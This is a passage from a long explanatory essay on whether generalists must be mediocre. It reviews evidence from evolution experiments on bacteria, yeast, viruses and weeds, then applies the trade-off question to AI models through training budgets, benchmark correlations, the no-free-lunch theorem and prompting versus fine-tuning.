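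By 20,000 generations, losses were easier to find. Some populations did worse than the ancestor in a dilute broth of mixed nutrients, and all of them grew worse above 40°C and below 20°C. Respiration tests also showed large declines on many foods, often the same ones in separate populations. In 2000, Cooper and Lenski attributed these losses to antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that help in one environment do harm in others. The alternative, a gradual accumulation of neutral mutations, seemed too slow. The ancestor acquired about one mutation per thousand genomes per generation, and neutral mutations spread through a whole population at the rate they arise in a single genome. Only about 20 would therefore have spread by then, in a genome with more than 4,000 genes. Mutators, the populations that had evolved higher mutation rates, also had not lost significantly more than the rest,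 as accumulation would predict.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found a fault in the respiration tests, which showed a decline even on glucose, although the bacteria had become about 70 percent fitter on it by generation 20,000. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the bacteria respired without growing. They therefore measured growth directly, in shaken cultures like those of the original experiment. The table shows the number of combinations of strain and food in which the bacteria grew faster or slower than the ancestor. The figures for the other populations at generation 20,000 and for the mutators at generation 50,000 are calculated by subtraction from the totals.

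| Generation | Populations | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 20,000 | Others | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | All | 165 | 99 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |
| 50,000 | Others | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | All | 119 | 167 |

By generation 50,000 the populations as a whole had become specialists, but this was because of the mutators. After 50,000 generations on only one food, the populations with normal mutation rates still grew faster than their ancestor more often than they grew slower. Some populations became mutators between the two dates, so the groups are not quite the same. Leiby and Marx also mostly chose foods on which earlier studies had reported losses, which made losses more likely to appear.

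A further experiment supported mutation accumulation. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, which matters less at lower temperatures. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, mutators recovered growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they had completely lost it. The other populations recovered it in 6 of 23.

Leiby and Marx found that a food's similarity to glucose did not predict whether the bacteria would get better or worse at using it. This result doesn't fit the expectation, explained in *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast*, that similar tasks will interfere with each other less than dissimilar ones.

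Some trade-offs remained in this experiment. Cooper still regards antagonistic pleiotropy as the best explanation of the early losses that many populations shared, and every population ended up with a narrower temperature range. But the expectation that 50,000 generations on one food must make a bacterium worse at using others was wrong for the populations with normal mutation rates.

### Other bacteria, yeasts and viruses

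A much shorter experiment shows side effects more clearly, because it leaves less time for mutation accumulation. Toll-Riera, San Millan and colleagues (2016), in *The Genomic Basis of Evolutionary Innovation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, let 380 populations of this bacterium adapt to 95 foods, four populations on each, for about 140 generations. They then took clones that had adapted to one food and tested them on the other 94. The clones they sequenced averaged fewer than two new mutations each, nearly all probably beneficial.

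Adaptation made the average clone grow worse on about 15 foods that its ancestor could use, but improvements on other foods were just as common. Some of these improvements may reflect adaptation to the plastic plates in which all the bacteria lived, since one gene mutated repeatedly in populations on ten different foods.

Losses on other foods were 70 percent greater when a clone had gained the ability to use a new food than when it had improved an existing ability. Clones with mutations in genes that have a close duplicate elsewhere in the genome got worse on about 10 foods on average, compared with 16 for the rest. One copy can change while the other keeps doing the original job. Extra capacity can therefore weaken a trade-off between foods, but carrying additional genes slows bacteria down, and they tend to lose copies that bring no benefit.

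Results from yeast are mixed too. Bakerlee, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics and variability in the pleiotropic effects of adaptation*, kept populations in one of three environments for 1,000 generations and tested them in five. They describe specialisation as "quite rare". The main exception was in the cold, where many populations did worse at 21°C after adapting to a different environment. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations reveals common, strong, and variable pleiotropic effects*, examined individual beneficial mutations instead of whole populations. Most had effects in other environments, helpful in some and harmful in others.

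In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared specialists and generalists directly by evolving 448 yeast lineages for 50 days with salt or copper, both toxic at high doses. The dose stayed constant for some lineages and changed daily for others. Adapting to high salt often reduced fitness without salt, and vice versa. Such trade-offs were rare with copper. Most lineages exposed to changing doses became middling generalists, but a few became fitter than the specialists in the specialists' own constant environments.

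Viruses can also become generalists without a trade-off. *The problem of mediocre generalists* describes an experiment in which some virus populations lived on only one of two cell types and others alternated between them. The alternating populations improved on both types, while those kept on one often did worse on the other. The same review cites a meta-analysis by Bono and colleagues (2017), which found that experiments reveal trade-offs more often when populations live in a single environment and when the experiments run longer.

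When a population adapts to one food and gets worse at using another, the loss shows only that selection did not prevent it. To test whether a generalist must be mediocre, an experimenter has to select for both abilities together. Populations selected this way often acquire mutations that improve both.

### The edge of what is possible

A population that starts far from its biological limits can improve at everything for a while, so a researcher may have to find those limits to find a trade-off. On a graph of two abilities, like the one for law and radiology, the outer edge of the cloud of points is called a Pareto front. Only types inside the front can improve at both abilities.

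Li, Petrov and Sherlock (2019) located two such fronts in yeast. *Defying Darwin's Demon*, by the same researchers, describes the phases a yeast population goes through when it has glucose. (The demon of the title is another name for a superspecies.) After an initial lag, the cells ferment the sugar, then respire the alcohol that fermentation leaves behind, and finally stop growing until more food arrives. Li and colleagues isolated thousands of clones with beneficial mutations and measured how each performed in the separate phases.

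Some mutations modestly improved every phase. But according to *Single nucleotide mapping of locally accessible trait space in evolving yeast*, no single point mutation in the yeast genome can take performance past the trade-off front between fermentation and respiration, or past the one between respiration and survival in the final phase. Both fronts bulge outwards, so short-term evolution may favour generalists along them, as it does in the formula of Egas and colleagues when the trade-off curve bulges.

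These fronts are limits on what one mutation can do to one ancestor, and several mutations might go further. Even so, the experiment shows how a smaller study could miss a trade-off. If an ancestor is far from the front and the researcher samples only a few descendants, some will improve at both abilities and none will reach the limit. The trade-off might also involve an ability that nobody measured.

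The limits on generalists seem to matter more over longer periods. Satterwhite and Cooper (2015) found that *E. coli* populations grown on a mixture of foods adapted as fast as specialists at first but later fell behind. A generalist with no apparent disadvantage may therefore not yet have reached the point where getting better at one task means getting worse at another.

### Two weeds in sun and shade

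Laboratory microbes live in simple conditions with plenty of food, which could hide drawbacks of being a generalist that matter in the wild. Griffith and Sultan (2012), in *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization*, looked for such drawbacks in two related weeds. The generalist, *Polygonum persicaria* (lady's thumb), grows in anything from full sun to moderate shade, while *P. hydropiper* (water pepper) grows mostly in full sun. Griffith and Sultan planted 1,472 seedlings from 46 inbred lines in an open field and a partly shaded pasture, some far apart and some crowded, and estimated how much seed each plant produced in its lifetime.

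With full sun and plenty of space, water pepper produced twice as much seed as lady's thumb, the generalist. Lady's thumb produced more in the other three conditions, although one of those differences was not statistically significant.

If a trade-off between sun and shade explained this, the lines within each species that did best in the sun should have tended to do worst in the shade. Griffith and Sultan compared every pair of conditions in both species and found only three significant correlations, all positive, meaning that lines that did well in one condition tended to do well in the other. They concluded that any trade-off they had missed must be very weak.

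One reason may be that a plant can adjust its growth to its surroundings. In the uncrowded plots, shade made the leaves of lady's thumb 60 percent larger, but those of water pepper only 27 percent larger. Because a plant can grow one kind of leaf in the sun and another in the shade, its traits don't have to be a compromise between the two, whereas a finch has to use the same beak on every seed.

Insects may partly explain the specialist's advantage in the sun. Japanese beetles and other insects ate less than 3 percent of water pepper's leaf area, but 16 to 22 percent of the generalist's in the sunny field. Griffith and Sultan suggest that this could also explain how water pepper became a specialist. A species that produces most of its seed in the sun is under weak selection in the shade, so mutations that do harm only in the shade can build up. They note that their evidence is consistent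 with this history but can't prove it.

Each species outperforms the other somewhere, as step 1 of the argument requires, but Griffith and Sultan found no sign of the constraint in step 2. Their evidence doesn't rule out the evolution of a plant that resists beetles, grows well in the shade and displaces both species. But the changes that help a plant in the shade may also make it easier for insects to eat, which could keep such a plant from evolving.

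### How specialists can stay ahead without a trade-off

Population geneticists have proposed several reasons why generalists might be mediocre even if no mutation that helps in one environment does harm in another. The simplest is that unused functions decay, as in the *E. coli* mutators. But this decay affects specialists, so it explains why they stay specialists but not why they outperform generalists in their own niche.

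Michael Whitlock (1996) and Tadeusz Kawecki (1994) argued that selection works less effectively on each of a generalist's abilities. Suppose a mutation raises reproduction by 2 percent in one habitat and has no effect elsewhere. Its average advantage is 2 percent in a species that lives only in that habitat and 1 percent in a species that spends half its generations there. In a large population, a new mutation with a small advantage s spreads to every member with a probability of roughly 2s, so this mutation has about a 4 percent chance in the specialist and a 2 percent chance in the generalist. Selection also removes harmful mutations that act in only one habitat less effectively from the generalist. In principle the generalist could be as good as the specialist in both habitats, but it gains improvements more slowly and loses them more easily.

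A generalist can make up for some of this by having a larger population. If using two habitats doubles its population, twice as many mutations arise, and as many succeed as in a specialist. But each takes longer to spread. The time is roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N, so the mutation in this example takes about 1,400 generations in a specialist population of one million and about 2,900 in a generalist population of two million. If the habitat keeps changing, perhaps because a host is evolving defences against a parasite, the generalist always lags further behind those changes than the specialist does.

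Susanna Remold (2012) suggested another reason, which is that a population of generalists may have fewer ways to improve further. This is because there are more genetic ways to become good at one thing than at several without a trade-off, and because a mutation's effect often depends on which other mutations are already present. However, *The problem of mediocre generalists* notes that over much longer periods, specialist lineages seem to go extinct more often than generalist ones.

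These mechanisms are a problem for step 2 as stated because, even without a trade-off, a specialist that improves faster can keep its lead as long as there is something new to adapt to. If nothing new arises and nothing else holds the generalist back, it should eventually catch up. Step 2 should therefore allow for the possibility that generality slows improvement as well as reducing performance.

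### Is there always a trade-off somewhere?

David Tilman argued for a much broader claim in *Diversification, biotic interchange, and the universal trade-off hypothesis* (2011). His evidence comes from times when a land bridge or sea passage joined regions whose species had evolved separately for millions of years, as when the Isthmus of Panama connected North and South America. If evolution could improve species without compensating costs, one region's species would probably have become better competitors by then, and they should have eliminated similar species from the other region soon after they met. Even a tiny advantage would have been enough to do this within tens of thousands of years, as in Hardin's bank.

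Tilman instead found in the fossil record that, with rare exceptions, ecologically similar molluscs, mammals, trees and other organisms coexisted for a million years or more after such meetings. Tilman argues that the species of both regions had always been subject to the same trade-offs. In this account, evolution moved them along a common surface, the equivalent of a Pareto front with many traits, and the species of neither region got beyond it.

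The argument is indirect, since fossils show that species coexisted but not why. Predators, disturbance or differences between places could also have protected inferior competitors. Tilman presents the universal trade-off as a possibility that needs further work.

Direct measurements have not found a trade-off that many models assume, between being good at finding food when it is scarce and eating quickly when it is plentiful. Ecologists have long called species that do the first "gleaners" and species that do the second "exploiters". In *Heterotrophic eukaryotes show a slow-fast continuum, not a gleaner-exploiter trade-off* (2020), Thomas Kiørboe and Mridul Thomas tested for the trade-off using published data on more than 500 species, from single-celled plankton to large mammals. They compared each species' maximum clearance rate (how much of its surroundings it can search for food in a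 given time) with the most it can eat in that time.

Species that were better at one tended to be better at the other, and this held within every group of organisms Kiørboe and Thomas examined. Allowing for body size weakened the relationship but did not reverse it. They describe the pattern as a range from slow to fast ways of life.

In *Biodiversity hypothesis called into question* (2020), a press release about the work, Thomas says that diversity is very hard to maintain without trade-offs. He suspects that the real trade-off is between feeding and safety, because an animal that searches harder for food is more likely to be eaten.

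This is a reasonable guess, and other research has documented a trade-off between growth and avoiding predators. But it has the same weakness as the exclusion principle, because when one proposed trade-off fails, ecologists infer another from the fact that many species still exist. Similarly, one would expect plankton that can both photosynthesise and eat other organisms to dominate the sea. Since they don't, ecologists have supposed that combining the two abilities must have disadvantages. *Trait trade-offs in phagotrophic microalgae* reviews the possible disadvantages and finds "no clear evidence" for them, with one possible exception among the ciliates.

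These results weaken the universal hypothesis but don't refute it. Tilman's hypothesis requires only some trade-off among all the traits that matter, and no study has measured all of them. Because that trade-off could involve any of these traits, the hypothesis is little help in predicting whether two particular abilities will conflict.

### Selection can imitate a trade-off

Even a real negative relationship between two abilities may not reflect a constraint. The ecologist Jeremy Fox explained why on the Oikos Blog in *Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?* (2011), adapting an argument by the economist Nick Rowe. Fox imagines firing a shotgun at a graph with one trait on each axis. Each hole is a possible organism, and the pellets land at random, so being good at one thing doesn't affect being good at the other. Selection then removes every organism that is worse than some other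 in both traits. The survivors lie along the upper right edge of the holes, which almost always slopes downwards. Rees Kassen, an evolutionary biologist, pointed out to Fox that the axes could also be performance in two environments.

Suppose there are 100 types whose scores in two environments are independent random numbers. The type with the best score in the first environment has only a 1 in 100 chance of also being the best in the second, so a superspecies is unlikely. If we go through the types from best to worst in the first environment, the k-th type survives only if its score in the second is the highest so far, which has a probability of 1/k. The average number of survivors is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Their order in the second environment is the reverse of their order in the first, so an ecologist who saw only the survivors would find a perfect trade-off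 between two unrelated abilities.

A trade-off of this kind should fade as new types appear. If scores run from 0 to 1, then on average one in 10,000 random types will score above 0.99 in both environments. A real constraint would prevent such a type from appearing. Step 2 requires a constraint, because an apparent trade-off that fades with further improvement cannot preserve niches indefinitely.

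Fox's argument most weakens evidence from comparisons of living species. If good competitors for one resource tend to be poor competitors for another, selection could have produced the pattern by removing species that were poor at both. Journal of Ecology Blog's *Ecological Inspirations* (2018) recounts a related criticism of many trade-off studies. A negative correlation between two traits doesn't show that selection for one would reduce the other.

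Experiments that apply such selection are less vulnerable. The *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* studies compared evolved strains with their own ancestors, so their results don't depend on which strains happened to survive competition with one another. The Grants knew which finches had died as well as which had lived. The yeast fronts need more careful interpretation, because the outer edge of any scatter of points slopes downwards. That study is persuasive because thousands of clones, with many different mutations, failed to get past the same edges.

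Tilman's fossil evidence also holds up better than one might expect. If two regions each contained 1,000 random types, with no constraint on any of them, about 7.5 types would survive in each region before they met, or 15 in all. When the regions joined, only about 8.2 of these would survive, a loss of roughly 45 percent, because many types from each region would be worse in both environments than some type from the other. With more than two traits the losses would be smaller, but we should still expect widespread extinction if nothing constrains either region. Tilman instead reports only rare exceptions to coexistence.

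The argument also makes the result on feeding rates more informative. If only those two rates mattered, selection should have removed the slow feeders and left a downward slope even without a constraint. The upward slope suggests that slow feeders have some other advantage, such as safety. Alternatively, selection may not have removed them because most of the 500 species never compete with each other. Kassen told Fox that trade-offs between environments are less common and weaker than biologists tend to expect. Fox suggested that migration and other processes often prevent the best type from taking over.

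The same caution applies to any market in which bad products disappear. If companies withdraw AI models that a rival beats on both quality and price, the models still on sale will show a trade-off between the two, even if someone could build a model that is both better and cheaper.

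## What would count as a trade-off for an AI model

Selection can make a trade-off appear where no constraint exists, as in Fox's shotgun example. With AI models, it is at least as easy to miss a real trade-off, because developers spend vastly more on some models than on others and those differences can hide it. To test step 3, the claim that general models lose nothing by their breadth or lose less as they grow, we have to specify what is competing, what resources it depends on and what the comparison holds fixed.

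### Models as competitors

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats a whole trained model, whose parameters stay frozen once it is in use, as the organism. In this analogy, a model reproduces when developers fine-tune it, distil it or build their next model from it. Changes to its design or training data are mutations, and good ideas spread between laboratories much as genes pass between bacteria. Training a single model counts as development, like the growth of an embryo, because selection acts on finished models.

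The resource is demand from customers, which pays for computers. Upkeep is the cost of running the model and developing its successors.

The analogy fails in ways that matter for niches. A finch population needs years of breeding before it can eat twice as many seeds, but a company with enough chips can start a thousand more copies of its model in an afternoon. Developers can also combine a law model and a radiology model, either by distilling them into one student model or by putting both behind a program that sends each question to the right one. Two species of finch can't do anything similar. If two AI models hold separate niches only because nobody has yet combined their abilities, the separation probably won't last.

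Engineers also look for a model's failures and fix them, whereas mutations are random. Dalla Riva argues that this difference is mostly harmless to the analogy, since deliberate fixes speed up the search without changing what selection favours. A more serious problem is that the paper's population model assumes that an AI model's fitness doesn't depend on which other models exist. In niche partitioning it does, because a specialist does best when few others serve its niche. With fixed fitness, the best type takes over by assumption, so this part of the theory can't be used to predict how many models will last. Dalla Riva also considers the population model's assumptions more plausible for small laboratory models than for the commercial market.

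### Three budgets

A trade-off exists only at a stated budget, and AI models have at least three that matter: the number of parameters, the training compute and the compute per answer. The first affects the other two. As a rough rule, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and answering takes about two per parameter for each token.

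Suppose a good law model needs 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and so does a good radiology model. In the worst case for a generalist, the two fields have nothing in common, so it needs separate parameters for each and has to train on both sets of text. It could use all its parameters on every question, or it could be a "mixture of experts", a network in which a router switches on only some of the parameters for each input.

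| | Parameters | Training calculations | Calculations per token when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 20 billion |
| Both specialists together | 20 billion | 12 × 10²² | 20 billion |
| Generalist using all its parameters | 20 billion | 24 × 10²² | 40 billion |
| Generalist using half at a time | 20 billion | 12 × 10²² | 20 billion |

The generalist with a router answers legal questions as well as the law specialist does, and for the same number of calculations. If the budget limits only the cost per answer, then, a developer can always match a specialist by adding the specialist's parameters to the generalist and switching them on when needed. If the budget limits parameters or training compute, anything spent on radiology is lost to law, and a law specialist with 20 billion parameters should beat the generalist. The same pair of tasks therefore shows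 a trade-off at two budgets and none at the third. (In practice the extra parameters still take up memory, which raises the cost per answer somewhat when there are few customers to share it.)

Dalla Riva counts a generalist with a router as one model because a single frozen function handles every input, but doesn't count a collection of copies fine-tuned separately for each task as one model. A customer who buys one product for all purposes may not care about the difference.

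Different abilities also seem to depend on different resources, such as parameters or training data. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that size explained 81 percent of the variance in how much factual knowledge models had stored, but only about half of the variance in their linguistic competence. Stored knowledge also rose about twice as fast with size as linguistic competence did. A trade-off over parameters is therefore most likely in tasks that require many facts, since a small model has to leave most facts out. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mathematical skill was strongly associated with the amount of training data, whereas common-sense reasoning was more closely associated with model size.

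*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports results less favourable to large generalists. It extracted eight underlying skills from test scores, and on seven of them the best models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters and training that closely matched the skill. Larger models without such training mostly scored near the average. This suggests that a model's training data can matter more than its size, but it doesn't show how well a large model would do with the same specialised training.

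### How large budgets hide trade-offs

In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained why animals that are good at one thing are often good at another, even when both draw on the same resources. In their model, each animal acquires some amount of resources and divides it between two traits. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* calls this the Y-model, because a single supply branches into two. If animals differ mainly in how they divide their resources, those with more of one trait have less of the other. If they differ mainly in how much they acquire, those that acquire more have more of both traits.

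Breadth involves a trade-off if a generalist does worse on a task than a specialist built with the same budget would. Suppose a model scores one point on a task for each unit of resources its developer puts into that task. A generalist with a budget of 40, split equally between law and radiology, scores 20 on each. It outscores a law specialist with a budget of 10, but a law specialist with a budget of 40 would score 40.

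We can work out how much budgets have to vary to hide a trade-off completely. Let the total budget have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let the share that goes to law average one half, with standard deviation s, and assume that it doesn't depend on the size of the budget. The scores in law and radiology are then positively correlated whenever

s² < σ² / 4(μ² + σ²).

If the standard deviation of budgets is 10 percent of their mean, the trade-off becomes visible once the standard deviation of the shares exceeds about 5 percentage points. If the standard deviation of budgets is three times their mean, that of the shares has to exceed 47 percentage points. The maximum is 50, when half of the developers spend everything on law and the other half spend everything on radiology. So in a field where some budgets are thousands of times larger than others, scores on the two tasks will almost always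 rise together, even though spending more of a budget on one task leaves less for the other.

Biologists often run into this problem. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites one meta-analysis that found little or no sign of the expected trade-offs in animals' observable traits, and another that found an overall positive genetic correlation between survival and other life-history traits. It suggests that differences in acquired resources may explain these findings. *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* concludes that only experiments could reveal such trade-offs unequivocally.

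The size of a model's budget may also depend on its breadth. A general model earns money from both law firms and hospitals, so its owner may have 40 to spend. The generalist in the earlier worked example won in a similar way, by feeding on two resources while needing only one upkeep. A comparison at equal budgets shows whether there is a trade-off, but competitors in a market will usually have unequal budgets.

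### Why benchmark scores rise together

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Its 2025 analysis of the underlying data, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, calculated the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, called the first principal component, accounted for about half of the variance, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar.

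In a later update, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark would. The index now draws on 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports scores for 264 models.

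The Y-model predicts these correlations even if breadth involves a trade-off, because training budgets vary so much. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence against a trade-off than they appear. Epoch AI warns that training compute and release date have a large influence on the figures. Almost any two tests will rank models similarly when the models span 2019 to 2025.

Two studies tried to remove some of this influence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component explained 90 percent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60 percent typical of human intelligence tests. After the average improvement over time was subtracted from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77 percent, and all ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated. However, models released in the same month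 can still have very different budgets, and subtracting the time trend doesn't remove the effect of those differences.

Krakauer also subtracted the general component. Seven of the ten correlations then became negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of trade-offs beneath the general factor. I don't think the average supports this. The general component is close to a plain average of the five scores, so the remainders must add up to roughly zero for each model. If five quantities have equal variances and always add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly −1/4, so random numbers would give the same result. The pattern of the correlations could still be informative, since the two hardest reasoning tests remained positively correlated (+0.59) while school arithmetic and graduate-level science were negatively correlated (−0.80).

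*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) controlled for the number of parameters instead. It used six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, and all 15 pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated across the 3,502 models whose size could be determined. The correlation between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, fell from about 0.5 to 0.32. In a selected group of 188 models, however, six pairs were negatively correlated. The correlation between MATH and MuSR in that group was −0.64, and controlling for size hardly changed it.

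The smaller group may reveal a trade-off that the larger one hides, but Sha and Zhao note that it over-represents well-known models. A model can become well known by being very good at either task, while models that are poor at both attract little attention, so Fox's argument applies and the selection alone could make the correlation negative. Within the group, the correlation was −0.68 for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 for larger ones. Sha and Zhao say this is consistent with larger models having room for more objectives, as the weaker version of step 3 predicts, but the largest class had only 50 models. The positive correlations in the full set aren't decisive either, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in training compute.

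Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. A trade-off at a fixed training budget exists only in the contingent world, where growing budgets make it hard to see.

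The second, much weaker component in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent world, though it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, and the benefits don't seem to have spread evenly. Correlations across finished models probably can't settle the question. A direct test requires training models on a fixed budget and varying how much of it goes to each task.

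### What "no free lunch" implies

Some people argue that breadth must involve a trade-off as a matter of principle. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready (1997). Under this theorem, any two algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, so no algorithm works best for every problem.

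For example, if three scans can each be healthy or diseased, there are eight possible sets of labels. A learning program sees the labels of two scans and has to guess the third. Whatever the two labels are, exactly two of the eight sets fit them, and the third scan is healthy in one and diseased in the other. Every rule for guessing is therefore right in half of the eight sets, including a rule that ignores the scans.

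This result shows that a learning method can succeed only by making assumptions that suit the problems it is used on. How different those assumptions need to be for law and radiology is an open question. The result doesn't favour specialists, because even a method designed for radiology does no better than a coin toss if every way of labelling the scans is equally likely. The theorem also compares learning methods, whereas a general model and a specialised one often come from the same method trained on different data.

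Real problems are a tiny and unusual sample of all possible ones. Fewer than one in 500,000 long strings of ones and zeros can be shortened by even 20 digits, so almost all possible data sets have no pattern to learn. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real data sets are far more regular than that, and that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of regularity. They showed that networks designed for images could find patterns in unrelated kinds of data. If real problems have enough in common, one set of assumptions can work for many of them.

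Goldfeder and colleagues also put the argument in terms of energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. That is true, but customers pay for a finite number of tasks, and some of the energy can serve several at once. Suppose that reaching a given standard in one task takes 1 unit of energy. If none of the work carries over, ten tasks take 10 units. If 90 percent of it serves all ten, they take 0.9 + 10 × 0.1, or 1.9 units. A specialist with the same budget would still do better at its one task, but by much less than if nothing carried over. So I think the energy argument gives a good reason to expect some trade-off when training compute is fixed, but it doesn't show whether the trade-off is large enough to matter.

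### A theorem in favour of generalists

Dalla Riva proves a contrary result. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and a model can predict badly if it treats two different situations as the same. Suppose two kinds of tumour are equally common, and the text of a radiology report goes on to say "benign" for one and "malignant" for the other. A model that doesn't distinguish them can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, which adds one bit to its prediction error at that point. Dalla Riva calls this avoidable error excess loss. If contracts never depend on the difference between the tumours, a model that specialises in law can ignore it without any excess loss on legal text.

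By the theorem, a generalist with no excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks has none on any of them, so it matches every specialist in that specialist's own field. This is because excess loss can't be negative, and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero.

Whether a generalist faces a trade-off depends on whether it can be perfect in every field it covers. Suppose law requires a model to distinguish four kinds of situation and radiology requires four others, and some cases, such as malpractice suits, can combine any of the first with any of the second. A generalist may need to keep 16 combinations apart. A model with only four internal states can be perfect at law or at radiology but not at both, while a model with 16 can be perfect at both. In this example the trade-off exists for small models but not for large ones, as the weaker version of step 3 says.

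However, adding parameters isn't enough by itself. Adding tasks also adds distinctions, so a model may need to keep growing to stay at zero, and Dalla Riva describes the outcome as an empirical question about the model and its tasks together. As long as larger models predict the same text better than smaller ones, the smaller ones can't have reached zero. The theorem also concerns the best predictions that a model's internal distinctions would allow. It doesn't show that ordinary training finds those distinctions, or that the model can fully use them with a given amount of compute per answer.

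A generalist whose average excess loss is close to zero can still leave a narrow field open to a specialist. If the excess loss averages 0.01 bits over 100 equally weighted tasks, all of it could fall on a single task, where it would be a full bit.

### The dispute over general intelligence

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, says that even human intelligence is not general. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what their survival required, and that we notice little else because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, but ordinary computers now play far better, so on this view he is good only compared with other people, who are bad at chess.

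Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis holds that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of the problems possible in principle.

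Both sides seem to me largely right, because they make different assumptions about time and memory. Hassabis's claim allows as much of both as necessary, so it doesn't show whether getting better at one task worsens performance at another when they are limited. Goldfeder and colleagues do limit them, but consider every possible problem, including endless numbers of problems that nobody will ever want solved. The argument about niches concerns limited time and memory and a limited list of tasks that someone will pay for.

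People also disagree less about what to build than one might expect. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI for folding both proteins and laundry could match a protein specialist unless it specialises internally, for instance with a router. A customer could still buy that internally specialised system as a single general model. Goldfeder and colleagues most want AI to learn new tasks quickly, and an animal that could do this would be an unusually flexible generalist.

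### Adjusting through the prompt

*Range expansion can promote the evolution of plastic generalism in coarse-grained landscapes* (Miller and Draghi, 2023) describes several ways to be a generalist, two of which matter here. A jack-of-all-trades has one fixed form that does moderately well everywhere. A plastic generalist senses which environment it is in and changes its form to suit, as the plant lady's thumb does when it grows larger leaves in the shade.

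In their model, the best value of a trait is 1,000 in one environment and 2,000 in the other. An organism with a fixed value of 1,500 has less than a thousandth of a specialist's fitness in either. A plastic organism that senses its environment correctly can have the best value in both, with no loss of fitness. The model includes no direct fitness penalty for plasticity, but plasticity is still hard to evolve. An organism has to respond more strongly to its surroundings and start from a lower baseline, and either change alone usually reduces its fitness in at least one environment. When populations had already settled a landscape with large patches, plasticity typically arose through rare double mutations. AI developers can make both kinds of change at once, so this obstacle matters less to them.

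A general model can adjust through its prompt, the text it receives with each request. If the prompt contains instructions, worked examples or a hospital's whole manual for writing radiology reports, the model will behave more like a radiology specialist, even though its weights haven't changed. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces a changed copy, which is closer to the evolution of a new type.

Adjustment of this kind takes extra computation because the model has to process the prompt as well as the question. With a 50,000-token manual and a 500-token question, the model processes about 100 times as much text as it would without the manual, although its owner can save some of this work by storing the processed manual for reuse. A fine-tuned specialist has the manual's lessons in its parameters and doesn't need to process it again. If fine-tuning costs $10,000 and the manual adds one cent to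 each answer, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after a million answers. A general model can therefore cost more per answer than a specialist even when its answers are just as good.

A prompt also can't supply every ability. Dalla Riva proves that prompting selects among the distinctions a frozen model can already make but never adds new ones. If no prompt can make a model respond differently to two kinds of tumour, someone has to retrain it. Longer prompts and step-by-step reasoning can only help it make better use of the distinctions it can already make.

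Models may also be slow to learn from practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, to see whether they improve with experience. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that they did. A radiologist gets better by reading thousands of scans, but a model with fixed weights can learn from earlier cases only if it is trained further or has a useful record of them in its prompt.

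## Transfer and interference inside one network

Finished models differ in size and training compute, so controlled experiments train several models with the same number of parameters or the same compute and vary only how many tasks share them. These experiments mostly find that training on more tasks lowers performance on individual tasks, and that this effect shrinks as models grow. How much it shrinks depends on whether parameters or compute are held fixed, and on how much there is to learn.

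### How tasks share weights

Transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another, and interference occurs when it makes performance on the other worse. Both happen because the tasks share parameters. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would rise as each parameter increased. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If a network is trained on both law and radiology, examples from both fields change the same parameters.

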